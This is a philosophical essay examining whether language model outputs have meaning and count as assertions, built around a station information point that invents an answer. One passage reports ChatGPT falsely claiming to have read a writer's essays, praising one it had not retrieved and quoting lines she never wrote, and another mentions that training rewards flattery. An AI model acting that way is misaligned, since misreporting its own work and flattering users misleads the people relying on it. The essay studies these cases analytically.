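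The main evidence for the premise about intentions comes from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita meant the animal, even though her hearers had good reason to understand it differently.

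A sentence can also have more than one interpretation without containing an ambiguous word. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with boys of his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses and either may own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle such matters. On their view, there is no fact about which woman the sentence about the glasses describes when a language model outputs it.

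Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that even an unambiguous sentence needs a speaker's intention, because intentions do more than choose among the meanings a language already provides. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions link them to meanings, but something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car's storage space in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. The speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She can't choose freely, because she needs some reason to think her audience will understand her. But without any intention, her words would not belong to one language rather than another.

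These intentions need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model works like this. Before the model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are short, common strings of characters, and gives each one a number. Tokens often don't match whole words, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. Developers train the model to predict the next token. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its numbers as standing for words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any intentions, they are about predicting tokens.

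This argument partly rests on an incomplete description of the models. "Bat" has the same representation in every context only when the text enters the network. As Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, the model then computes a new representation for each occurrence from the surrounding text. Training pushes the representation of "racket" in one direction when words such as "tennis" and "serve" are nearby and in another when the text has "din" and "banging", and there is strong evidence that trained models separate word senses this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that keeping two patterns of numbers apart is not the same as intending to talk about tennis. But then their objection must be that the model fails to refer to anything in the world, and ambiguity is no longer good evidence for that.

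If both premises are right, the designed domain makes no difference to what a language model's outputs mean. Its sentence about the lift would be meaningless, and so would a correct answer to a question about the 10.15 to York, which is the kind of question the station installed it to answer.

A script has an advantage here because its words can get their meaning from its author's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since Carson meant something by her words and the machine preserves them, but they deny that language models preserve the meanings of their training texts in this way. The station's recording is clearly a copy, and the station's template program is close to one, although its author never considered most of the sentences it produces. Stone and Stojnić mention a similar puzzle about form letters from a bank,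 in which "you" refers to a customer the designers never met.

Borrowed intentions may not extend to every context, however. Suppose a British car manufacturer records the warning "The boot is open", and someone later ships the car to Toronto. The warning's author could expect British drivers to understand it but had no reason to expect this of Canadians. If a speaker can only mean what she has reason to think her audience will grasp, it is doubtful that the recording still means anything about the back of the car. On this view, the designed domain can limit a script's meaning because the author intended it for a particular audience.

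### Convention without intention

Stone and Stojnić agree that today's chatbots probably lack intentions to communicate, but argue that a sentence can be meaningful without them. They call meaning "a low bar" and hold that a chatbot's output can have its ordinary English meaning even if the chatbot has no mind and means nothing by it.

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, ChatGPT replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She supplied a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called the piece "stunning" without having retrieved the text. Later she asked whether it was actually reading her work. It replied that it was reading "every word", and it mentioned a line about Madonna and quoted a phrase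 about Instagram, neither of which she had written.

Stone and Stojnić point out that critics call these replies false, and only something with content can be false. Someone who denies that the replies are meaningful would have to say that ChatGPT produced strings that readers tend to interpret as false claims. Stone and Stojnić find this wording cumbersome and worry that it would make all meaning, even in human speech, just a matter of how the audience interprets the words.

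The conversation doesn't settle the dispute, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain why readers judge the replies as if they were false. Stone and Stojnić's examples of human mistakes are better evidence for their view. In one, a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She did not intend to use the word "rats", yet her sentence is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. In another, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient can truthfully claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

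These cases show that a word can have a meaning its speaker did not intend. But the contestant still intends to speak English and to say something about animals, so the cases don't show that words can have meaning when their producer has no intentions. Stone and Stojnić therefore need to explain what makes a string of letters a word.

Stone and Stojnić base this account on how people produce speech. In psycholinguistic models, a speaker has a mental lexicon, a network of items that each connect a word's meaning, grammar and sound. When the speaker wants to express a concept, several related items become active. The most active one determines what the speaker says, and it is sometimes the wrong one. According to Stone and Stojnić, the selected item determines which word the speaker has used, and the item belongs to that word because of its history. "Racket" for sports equipment goes back through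 French to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of sound. A wave that leaves the letters of "racket" in the sand hasn't selected an item, so it hasn't produced a word. A language model has acquired its items from texts that are part of this history, and it selects among them when it generates a sentence.

This account also explains Sita's false statement about the bat. She selected the item for the animal, so she used the word for the animal, whatever her hearers thought. The account can therefore match the judgement Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on without making her intention decisive.

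Pronouns are more difficult, since "she" and "him" have no fixed reference. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules about how sentences connect determine what they refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. They also cite "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which people find odd even though Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the speaker obviously means her. Here the rule seems to override common sense, which suggests that guessing the speaker's intention is not enough to interpret a pronoun. But when a sentence has two possible structures, something must still determine which one it has. For a language model, that would have to be a fact about how it produced the sentence. Stone and Stojnić accept that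 such phenomena need much more investigation.

If convention is enough to give words meaning, a system's words keep their meaning outside its designed domain. "The lift at platform 4 is working" means the same thing whether an employee or a language model says it, and whether or not anyone expected the question. Stone and Stojnić compare a language model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. They also accept that the output of a mindless program can have meaning when the program only finds passages in a collection of texts and stitches them together. On this view, something other than a lack of meaning prevents machines from making "meaningful relevant assertions" in new contexts.

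Stone and Stojnić extend the point to new names. When researchers asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to rename a historical figure and describe him, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Stone and Stojnić argue that the name refers to Robespierre because the description fits him, and that it would still refer to him if a human friend had written the text to describe the politician Paul Barras and got the facts wrong. That judgement is less secure than the one about rats, because one could also say that the friend has written a false description of Barras. But an invented name is an extreme case, and the sentence about the lift contains only familiar words.

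### Meaning within a pretence

Those who think the outputs are meaningless have to explain how anyone learns from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give the outputs "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Nothing determines what "bat" means here, but the reader sensibly takes it to mean the animal, because that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something.

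Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) gives a fuller account of such pretence, in which chatbot outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Mallory draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop in a game of make-believe directs the players to imagine something. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is meant to imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. Likewise, if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could read and enjoy it although nobody wrote it.

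Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret an anecdote about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program, yet after a short conversation with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory argues that she was more likely imagining a conversation about private matters and wanted to be alone for it, much as a theatregoer can cry for a character without believing that anyone has died. If she had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, Mallory argues, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night.

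A pocket calculator shows how such a game of pretence can provide knowledge. On Mallory's view, its display contains marks that the user treats as numerals. The same marks would mean something different if the user turned the calculator upside down to spell words. The user learns the sum because the marks reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. A Ouija board, on which players spell out messages supposedly from spirits, supports a similar pretence, but its messages don't reliably match the facts.

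Fictionalism describes some uses of chatbots better than others. Mallory accepts that a person who argues with a bot on social media, believing it to be human, is simply mistaken. A traveller who asks about a lift may know she is using a machine and still not think of herself as playing. Mallory could reply that the pretence need not feel like a game, but then the pretence is harder to distinguish from simply reading an English sentence.

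A system's designed domain doesn't limit fictional meaning, since users can interpret any string that looks like English as English. Mallory therefore treats scripts and learned systems alike. The domain may still limit what users can learn, since the system's answers outside it may have no reliable connection with the facts.

### Content that depends on training

Externalists also deny that a speaker's inner states alone fix what her words are about, but they emphasise causes and surroundings. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, a name gets its reference at a kind of baptism, and speakers then pass it on in a chain. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can use his name to talk about him because the chain leads back to him.

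In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this idea to an imaginary system called SmartCredit. It gives Lucie, who wants a mortgage, a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She asks why "550" means anything about her creditworthiness. Looking inside the system doesn't help, because it is a neural network with about 150,000 connections, and no part of it obviously stands for credit risk. Cappelen and Dever compare this search to examining a banknote's atoms to find what makes it valuable.

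Cappelen and Dever look at how the bank's programmers trained SmartCredit. The programmers gave it records of past customers, each with an assessment of that person's risk. A scoring function measured how far the system's output was from the assessment, and the network adjusted its connections to improve the score. Kripke's account doesn't apply directly, since SmartCredit never points at anything and never intends to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training takes the place of baptism, and that the output is about high risk because training tied it to high risk.

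It is not always clear which property training has tied the output to. If a programmer mistakenly labels three safe customers as high risk, the labels match "high risk or one of these three people" better than they match "high risk". The scoring function can also matter. Suppose a customer is high risk, but the system lowers its estimate of that probability from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, raises the penalty from 1.960 to 1.996, an increase of less than 2%. The log-loss score, which uses the logarithm of the probability, raises it from 2 to 3, an increase of 50%. Training on log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly.

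Cappelen and Dever then imagine that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. With one scoring function, the simplest property that fits its outputs might be "high risk". With the other, it might be "bitcoin speculator, or high-risk person who is not a bitcoin speculator". They choose between such interpretations by asking which would give the system's users more knowledge. The answer depends on how many bitcoin speculators there are and what the bank plans to do with the scores.

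On this view, the domain can affect meaning. It seems to follow that if the bank took SmartCredit to a city full of bitcoin speculators, the same score from the same network could come to mean something different, even if nobody noticed. This is uncomfortable because, to know whether the system has become less accurate in the new city, the bank needs the scores to mean the same in both places.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise another problem for the idea that a name in a system's output refers to the main source of the information associated with it in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer dominates the training texts, then on this view a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer, so the training history gives the name the wrong content in the new context. An externalist could avoid this by letting the current conversation help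 determine who the name refers to, but then training alone would no longer fix the content.

### Functions and the conditions that shaped them

Some philosophers explain what a state represents by its function. An etiological function is one that something has because of its history. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive. If a kind of brain activity helped the ancestors of today's frogs survive because it carried information about flies, then carrying that information is its function, and on this theory the activity represents flies.

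Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* did much to establish this approach, also described what she called Normal conditions. These are the conditions under which earlier items of a kind performed their function in the way that explains why the kind survived. They don't have to be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is still a Normal condition for their function.

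If someone in a laboratory rolls dark pellets past a frog, the frog's fly-related activity may occur even though there are no flies. The activity still has its old function and still represents a fly, so the frog is in error. In general, a state is more likely to misrepresent outside the conditions that shaped it, but it still has content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can give the internal states of language models such functions. If an internal state survives a chatbot's further training because it carries information that helps the model produce true answers, it has a function that depends on how the world is. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track board positions, because this helps it predict the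 next move.

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that this kind of theory gained its credibility from animals without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for adequate language. The objection is strongest where training rewards what sounds right. Stone and Stojnić note, in discussing ChatGPT's flattery, that people who rate chatbot answers often prefer one that supports their mistake to one that corrects it. The states that survive training may therefore carry information about raters' preferences rather than about the world. The objection is weaker for a board game, where a move's legality doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

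A function can also be unclear in cases unlike those that shaped it. Suppose that developers trained the station's language model on questions about equipment, each with an accurate document that contained the answer. An internal state might have survived training because it carried information about whether the equipment worked, or about whether the document stated that it worked. These always matched in training, but they can differ at the station because the timetable doesn't mention lifts. If the state now occurs and leads to a "yes", it represents either that the lift works, which may be true, or that the timetable states this, which is false. The training history doesn't determine which.

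*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a short conference paper from 2026, rejects the appeal to training history. AI systems are artefacts, so their functions depend partly on what people intend them to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's "deployment function", even if its developers trained it only to predict text. An internal component has a function if it contributes to what the whole system is for, even if nobody knows that it does. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the paper argues that the minerals still had the function of forming them because this served the concrete's purpose.

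The paper's main argument for this account is that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how it performs the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from the tasks it was trained on. This is a good practical reason to prefer deployment functions when explaining a system's current successes, but it doesn't show that training history is irrelevant to content.

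Deployment functions would also move the boundary of the domain. If the railway starts using its language model to answer questions about lifts, the system acquires that function at once, without further training. On this account, functions can come from use as well as design, so a traveller who asks about a lift may extend the system's function without the railway's agreement. But a new purpose doesn't by itself give the model any component that serves it. If no internal state carries information about lifts, nothing in the model seems to have the component-level function needed to represent a lift.

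These theories of function mainly concern internal states. Mallory points out that a parrot's brain may represent things even though the words the parrot repeats mean nothing. Conversely, if Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentence "The lift at platform 4 is working" keeps its ordinary meaning even when the states that produced it have no clear content.

### Old words and new cases

Convention may leave some new cases undecided. In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann asked what people would say of a creature next door that looked like a cat but later grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. Existing usage doesn't settle whether it is a cat. He called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and a stricter rule could fix that. "Gold" may have a precise definition, but someone could still find a substance that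 passes every known test for gold and gives off a new kind of radiation. No definition can cover every possibility, because nobody can foresee them all.

Suppose the lift at platform 4 goes up but not down. It isn't obvious whether the sentence "The lift is working" is true. This kind of doubt, called open texture, is the same whether an employee, a template or a language model produces the sentence, so it does not distinguish machines from people.

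Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) describes imaginary isolated islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a "bird" if they first see one flying, but not if they first find one crashed in the jungle. Either way, they believe they are using the word as they always have. Since their use of the word depends on how they happen to discover aeroplanes, it is doubtful that "bird" already stood for a property that either included or excluded them.

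For both SmartCredit and the station's language model, two interpretations fit all or nearly all the cases that shaped the system but give different results in a new one. This is the main way a domain can limit meaning for learned systems, and only views that tie content to training or use allow for it. The limit depends on the cases a system has met or how people use it, so it need not match the domain its designers had in mind. The islanders' word had the same problem without any designer, so the limit gives no reason to think that machines are confined to a domain in a way that people are not.

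People and machines may still differ in how they deal with such a gap. An employee who knows that the lift goes up but not down can say so without using the word "working". A template program that can output only "working" or "out of order" has to use one of them. A language model can produce the longer description if it has the information.

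## Whether a learned system's outputs count as assertions

Even if "Yes, the lift at platform 4 is working" has its ordinary English meaning when the station's language model produces it, it might not be an assertion, just as an actor's line on stage is not. A sentence is an assertion only if something that can assert puts it forward, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert.

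*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that a learned system's outputs can be assertions. In one of its examples, a model without access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM". The paper uses Austin's distinctions to class this as the illocutionary act of asserting, and criticises models for systematically making assertions without access to any justification. By the same reasoning, the invented answer about the lift is an assertion, though an improper one. The opposing view is that a language model asserts nothing, even when its answer about the 10.15 to York is correct. If so, leaving the designed domain does not change the illocutionary force of the system's outputs, because they were not assertions inside that domain either.

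Part of the disagreement is about what assertion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative accounts, which treat norms or normative relations as essential to assertion, from descriptive accounts, which do not. The arguments against machine assertion divide in a similar way. Some concern a machine's inability to answer for its outputs, and others concern the beliefs and intentions it seems to lack.

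### Descriptive functions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity is capable of assertion only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. During pre-training, when a language model learns only to predict text, an output does its job if it is a probable continuation, whether or not it is true. Given a quiz that a weak pupil has half completed, a good predictor may well fill in the rest with more wrong answers. Butlin and Viebahn therefore hold that a model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. But developers usually tune the model afterwards, and they may reward answers for correctness or for "groundedness", meaning support from a source. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model tuned in this way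 may meet the first requirement, but argue that it still fails the second.

The second requirement comes from their view of assertion as a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions:

1. The speaker's conversational partners keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
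3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker, because it is contrary to the speaker's interests.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition, since users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some chatbots might also meet the second, because developers use people's judgements of a model's credibility to shape how it responds. Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots fail the third.

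Butlin and Viebahn explain the need for the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users therefore track its credibility, and it responds. But it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it, since nothing is at stake for it. Butlin and Viebahn do not give a full account of interests. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

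Chatbots may be further from meeting the second condition than Butlin and Viebahn allow. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a program that scores possible outputs. Stone and Stojnić point out that these scores track the combined preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the current user. If the traveller finds the lift broken, she may never trust the information point again, but her distrust alone doesn't change the language model. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement is about the agents a system interacts with, whereas the model was shaped by the earlier judgements of other people.

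The third condition may be too strict. A tourist who gives a stranger wrong directions an hour before flying home loses nothing when the stranger discovers the mistake, but she has still made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is capable of being sanctioned even if nobody ever sanctions her. That saves the condition, but makes it about what kind of thing the speaker is rather than what follows from a particular utterance. Freiman and Miller, who ask how passengers learn from a gate announcement, would see little reason to impose the condition.

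The internet forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and how she should deal with its publisher, depend on the process behind it. If two people publish identical texts after quite different trains of thought, the difference matters to the reader even though she has only the text. The post also holds that someone who publicly asserts a proposition should stake some reputation on it. This directly challenges Freiman and Miller's comparison of a human and an automatic gate announcement, but it shows only that readers have good reason to want a speaker with something to lose, not that there is no assertion without one.

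### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the idea of chatbot assertion seriously. One is that being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. People use them as they do only because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This function also fits the common view that assertions aim at truth.

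Another reason is that chatbots seem to do different things with words. They ask questions, give warnings, join in games and quote other people. Researchers who worry about "hallucination", in which a model presents falsehoods as facts, assume that the model presents some outputs as facts and not others. They worry less about a false sentence if the user's request began "Write a short fictional story about".

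The remaining reason is how chatbots behave. People expect someone who makes an assertion to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree, unlike a recorded announcement, which does none of it. Williams and Bayne conclude from this only that the case for counting chatbots as speakers is much stronger than the case for a clock or a thermometer.

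A system can stand by a claim without any grounds for it. ChatGPT, for example, stood by its claim to be reading Guinzburg's work although it had not retrieved the text. If such behaviour helps to make an output an assertion, it does so for invented answers as well as for well-founded ones.

### Four objections

Williams and Bayne consider four objections. In reply to each, they argue that chatbots may have the missing feature in part.

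The objection from understanding is that a speaker must understand what she asserts, and a system trained only on text cannot know what "red" or "feathery" stands for. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding can be partial. Blind people have some grasp of "red" because they know how it relates to other concepts. For concepts such as addition, permissibility or gene, these relations may matter more than sensory experience. The leading systems now also process sound and video, so an objection to text-only systems doesn't apply to them.

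The objection from attitudes is that asserting a sentence takes more than understanding it. On many accounts, the speaker must also be able to believe or disbelieve the sentence and have the right kind of intention. Bernard Williams raised this objection about his machine. Bracker, van Woudenberg and Ranalli raise a similar one about ChatGPT in a summary in PT-AI's *Posters I Abstracts*. They argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise and lacks knowledge, belief and intention.

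Williams and Bayne answer that belief and intention may also come in degrees, and that some internal states of language models look a little like beliefs because they track whether a statement is true. For intention, they cite work on function vectors, which are compact internal patterns that correspond to a task, such as translating from English to Spanish or naming a country's capital. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by changing these patterns, which suggests that the patterns guide what the model does, as intentions guide action. But an intention to translate a sentence is not an intention to inform anyone of its content, so this evidence has limited relevance to assertion.

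The objection from mind-reading relies on Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief. A speaker who cannot think about other minds has no such intentions. In 2024, Williams and Bayne judged that language models' ability to reason about mental states was "at best brittle", based on tests of models that developers have since replaced. The reply to the objection, which does not depend on those tests, is that children under three arguably lack this ability too, and adults often converse by cruder methods than Grice described.

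The last objection is that, on some views, a speaker can assert only if the norms of assertion apply to it, just as people can play chess only if the rules of chess are in force. Philosophers have proposed that a speaker must understand those norms, commit to them, or, as Butlin and Viebahn hold, be open to sanctions. Williams and Bayne think chatbots plausibly have an implicit grasp of the norms, since their behaviour mostly conforms to them. On sanctions, they regard meeting two conditions out of three as a partial success.

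### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne use the term "proto-asserter" for something that has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in a limited way. One example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but it is doubtful that she fully understands her words, can reason about her father's beliefs, or worries about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child who can take only a few hesitant steps and isn't quite a walker yet.

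Williams and Bayne class chatbots, like toddlers, as proto-asserters, though with a different mix of features. Chatbots conform to the norms of assertion much more closely than toddlers do, but Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are nearer to full assertion overall. The self-calibrating thermometer is hardly a candidate, since it cannot explain its readings, switch from fact to fiction or understand anything. Williams and Bayne think that if an engineer added these abilities one at a time, it would become less obvious with each addition that the thermometer was not even a proto-asserter.

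Freiman and Miller seem to treat quasi-assertion as a kind of assertion, whereas proto-assertion falls short of assertion as toddling falls short of walking. Quasi-assertion also requires only a resemblance to human speech and conformity to an epistemic norm, so announcements from an airport loudspeaker can qualify. Williams and Bayne argue that the concept misses what is distinctive about chatbots. Freiman seems to have noticed a related difference. According to Williams and Bayne, he observed in a 2024 article on AI testimony that an algorithm generates a chatbot's replies without direct human involvement. In that respect, the replies differ from a recorded "Please mind the gap".

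Cappelen and Dever more radically suggest finding a less human-centred concept of assertion that machines could fully satisfy. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has yet produced such a concept or shown that it is better than existing ones. They also reject Mallory's fictionalism because it treats chatbots and pocket calculators as props of the same kind that differ only in how well they support the pretence.

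Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, deny that speech acts come in degrees. They call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". The toddler is a good reason to think that the abilities behind assertion develop gradually, but Green and Michel can accept that. The ability to understand a contract also comes in degrees, and courts still have to decide whether a signature is binding. The term "proto-assertion" therefore describes a speaker's abilities better than it describes any single utterance.

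It may also be a mistake to look for a single scale. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, a colloquium talk, proposes that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees. He thinks this explains why people feel both that language models can assert and that they can't. *Do LLMs Speak?*, by Leighton, similarly treats whether a model has said anything as relative to a framework. This kind of pluralism explains the conflicting intuitions well, but some purposes call for a particular conception. If the traveller wants to know whether anybody owes her an explanation when the lift turns out to be broken, she needs a conception based on commitment, and knowing that the output counts as an assertion in some other sense doesn't help her.

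### Respect

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models lack a moral attitude that assertion requires. He uses "assertion" for a particular way of transmitting knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word as part of a joint inquiry. To learn its nature, he concentrates on its most successful cases, as a chemist would study pure gold and not alloys. He argues that people in these cases cooperate in Grice's sense. They aim to be informative, relevant and clear, and to say only what they know, because they want to get things right for the other person.

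This involves what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give a partner's conversational goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished respect from admiration. Someone with no interest in stamps can admire a collector's knowledge without acting differently, but a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook takes it into account when choosing his moves.

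The boxer's opponent owes him nothing in return for this respect. But Almotahari argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is "mooching". So if a language model had discursive respect for the traveller, she would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that people owe present-day models no such respect. He concludes that the models have no discursive respect, cannot be cooperative speakers and therefore cannot assert. A surly clerk who doesn't care whether the traveller catches her train is no counterexample, because the argument requires only the ability to cooperate.

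Almotahari also answers Freiman and Miller. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models cannot make quasi-assertions. If it doesn't, it transmits knowledge in a fundamentally different way from the human one. A defender of the models might reply that they have "quasi-respect", a machine equivalent that plays the same role as respect. Almotahari rejects this because part of the role of respect is to give those who respect others a claim to respect in return, and the models have no such claim.

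The argument depends on the premise that nobody owes language models this kind of respect. Someone convinced that a model does weigh the traveller's goal could reject that premise and conclude that the traveller owes the model some consideration. Almotahari cannot defend the premise by saying that models lack respect, because that is what he is trying to prove. He would need an independent reason, and the obvious one is that a model has no interests to consider. His argument would then rest on much the same ground as Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. It also depends on his narrow use of "assertion", which he acknowledges is partly a choice of terminology.

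### Personhood and loose talk

Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, a keynote talk to dialogue researchers, reached a similar conclusion from the idea of commitment. On his account, to assert something is to commit oneself to having good reasons for it, and a commitment must be able to have consequences when broken. Schlangen argues that only a person, an individual with reasons to care for itself, can face such consequences. A chatbot's owner can restore it from a backup, and it is unclear whether "the chatbot" is one running copy or all of them. He therefore concludes that language models produce only "loose talk", not assertions. He notes that the argument works at least for theories that define assertion by commitment or by a constitutive rule, so those who define it by the speaker's attitudes need not accept it.

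Loose talk can still change what people believe. The difference appears when someone challenges the belief. Suppose the traveller tells a friend that the lift is working, and he asks how she knows. If a member of staff told her, she can refer him to that person, who then has to give reasons. Philosophers call this passing the epistemic buck. If she got the claim from the language model, Schlangen holds that she cannot pass the buck to it, although she may have thought she could.

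Schlangen considers several remedies. Users can abandon a bad model and developers can retrain it, but this provides accountability only in aggregate, not for a particular answer. He argues that raising accuracy above 95% would make challenges unnecessary only for trivia, because knowledge in most domains doesn't consist of isolated facts that are simply right or wrong. He also thinks that adding a source to every claim doesn't help, because the attribution is as unreliable as the claim. That is too pessimistic when the source is easy to check. A traveller who can open the cited timetable doesn't need to trust the citation, although she then no longer needs to rely on the model's answer either.

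### What varies with the subject

Whether a system has interests or is a person doesn't depend on the subject of a conversation. If the station's language model has nothing to lose and no claim to respect when it answers a question about the 10.15 to York, the same is true when it answers one about a lift. On views that make any of these a condition of assertion, current models don't assert anything, inside or outside their designed domain.

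Some of a system's outputs can have a descriptive function while others lack one. Suppose the developers rewarded the station's model for correct answers about trains and for pleasant replies to small talk. "The 10.15 leaves from platform 4" then has the function of being true, and "What a lovely day for a journey" probably doesn't. The invented "yes" about the lift is harder to classify. If tuning gave the model a general function of answering questions correctly, the "yes" has the function of being true and fails to fulfil it. The "yes" is merely probable text if the model's function covers only questions about trains. The training history may not settle which function the model has. But on the broader reading, a system can have the function of stating truths even on subjects where it seldom does so.

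Hearers can also judge credibility subject by subject. A regular passenger may learn to trust the information point about trains but not about lifts, just as she trusts a friend about films but not about medicine. This is easier when she soon finds out whether what she was told is true. Schlangen observes that "This is the correct solution" does less harm when a test follows soon. A traveller will find out about the lift within minutes, but she may never learn whether a chatbot's advice about a will was sound. Still, a speaker can make assertions about a new subject without a track record on it. A stranger can assert that the station is on the left even if nobody has ever checked her directions.

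Whether a system can respond to correction depends on how it is deployed. When the traveller reports that the lift is broken, the model may withdraw its answer, but the next traveller could get the same "yes" unless the railway stores such reports. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a comparable problem with promises. A promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the promised act. Deployment determines what a language model can do, so some of its promises are empty from the moment it makes them. "I will message you when the lift is repaired" would be empty at an information point that cannot send messages, though the same model could keep the promise in a phone app that can.

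The features that Williams and Bayne emphasise also vary. A model may grasp numbers better than colours. It can defend its answer about the 10.15 by citing the timetable, but to defend its answer about the lift, it has to invent grounds. On their view, then, the model could be closer to assertion in one reply than in another.

People also switch between asserting and using words in other ways. When the flight attendant announces the arrival time after her joke about smokers, she changes what she is doing while her abilities stay the same. A learned system changes in a similar way when a user asks it for fiction and then for facts, though it can be harder to tell where the change happens. Suppose a child asks the information point for a story about the lift at platform 4, and the model writes that the lift breaks down one night with a family of mice inside. The child's mother, who has a pushchair,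 interrupts to ask whether the lift is working now, and the model outputs "Yes, it is working again". If a person had been telling the story, her intention would settle whether this answer was part of it. For the model, the only evidence may be the wording of the request and the purposes for which developers tuned it, and these may conflict.

A change of subject alone is less likely to remove an output's force, because people install information points to answer whatever passengers ask about the station, and developers usually tune language models to answer questions in general. If the model's function were to be correct only about trains, a traveller who went on to ask about lifts would get mere text instead of assertions, with no sign of the change. If systems with this broader function can assert or proto-assert at all, the invented "yes" is more plausibly an unwarranted assertion than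 no assertion.

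## What "outside the domain" means for a system that learns

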